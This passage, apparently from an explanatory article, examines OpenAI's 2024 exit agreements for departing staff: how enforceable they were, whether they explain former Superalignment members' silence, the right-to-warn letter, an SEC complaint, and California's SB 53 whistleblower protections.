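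That overstates the ruling, 372 NLRB No. 58. It does reject severance agreements that ban criticism of the employer or discussion of the agreement's own terms, much as OpenAI's papers did. But it rests on employees' rights to act together over pay and conditions, and it doesn't cover managers. An engineer who wanted to warn colleagues about the exit terms would have had a good case. Leike ran a team and wanted to tell the public that OpenAI was neglecting the dangers of future AI, so the ruling probably wouldn't have helped him much.

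Whether the terms were enforceable matters less than it seems to, because a contract can influence people's behavior even if a court wouldn't enforce it. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that most contracts never reach a court and most people take their terms at face value. An employee who wrongly believes that a non-compete clause binds them may not look for a better job. If a dispute does reach court, the judge ignores the invalid term, so the company is usually no worse off for having included it. OpenAI's former staff had a week to decide whether to risk possibly millions of dollars on a doubtful legal theory. Refusing to sign would have been a hard choice even with a good chance of winning a lawsuit against a company valued at about $80 billion.

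### Did the agreements explain the silence?

Piper wrote that speculation had filled the gap after Sutskever and Leike resigned because no former OpenAI employees were talking. HN users therefore heard little from former members of the Superalignment team as they argued over whether it had been useful. Some took its lack of visible results as a sign that it had done little, but the exit terms gave former members a strong reason not to defend it by criticising the company.

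The explanation is incomplete, however. Leike criticised OpenAI publicly only three days after resigning, and Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Staff still at the company had other reasons to be careful. Seeing Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed over alleged leaks might well have kept a researcher quiet, even one who had never seen an exit agreement. Aschenbrenner maintained that his discussions with outsiders were normal at OpenAI. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi argued that if they were in fact against the rules, a policy of firing people for discussing important but non-confidential facts about safety would be even worse.

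Some former employees spoke more freely after OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clauses, but only up to a point, which suggests that the clauses may not have been the main obstacle. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter on the right to warn the public about AI risks. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless but offering few details.

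OpenAI's statement of 22 May released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, but did not mention their promises to keep its secrets. A former employee could therefore write that the company is reckless, but might not be able to describe the internal test or the meeting that convinced them. Readers would then get a general accusation without evidence, which is easy to dismiss, and a sceptic could conclude that the former employee had little to reveal.

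### Doubts about the release, and later protections

Outsiders also found it hard to check whether OpenAI had released everyone. *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, cited a Bloomberg report as confirmation that OpenAI would release all employees from one-sided agreements. A commenter objected that the company had not said "all". The commenter argued that OpenAI could have written only to people unlikely to cause trouble and still gotten the same headline, because anyone it left out would be unable to complain.

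The most useful answer came from someone who had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release. All of them later said that OpenAI had released them, and they had no obvious shared trait that would explain why the company would release them but not most others. The same person knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the message, except people with mutual agreements, including Sutskever. A critic replied that several former policy leaders seemed to qualify but had not said they were free. Their silence is weak evidence against a broad release, because former employees may not want to announce the state of their contracts. The release was probably broad, but reports from about six people can't show that it covered everyone.

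In July 2024, an anonymous complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, alleged that OpenAI had used illegal agreements to stop staff from reporting safety concerns to federal authorities, according to Longterm Wiki. The complaint asked for an investigation. Keeping staff from talking to a regulator is more serious than keeping them from criticising the company online, which was the charge Piper had made in May.

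California has since passed a law, SB 53, that protects AI whistleblowers. In force since January 2026, it covers staff at frontier AI developers who work on the most serious safety risks. It protects them when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can act on it, so it would not have protected Leike's public posts.
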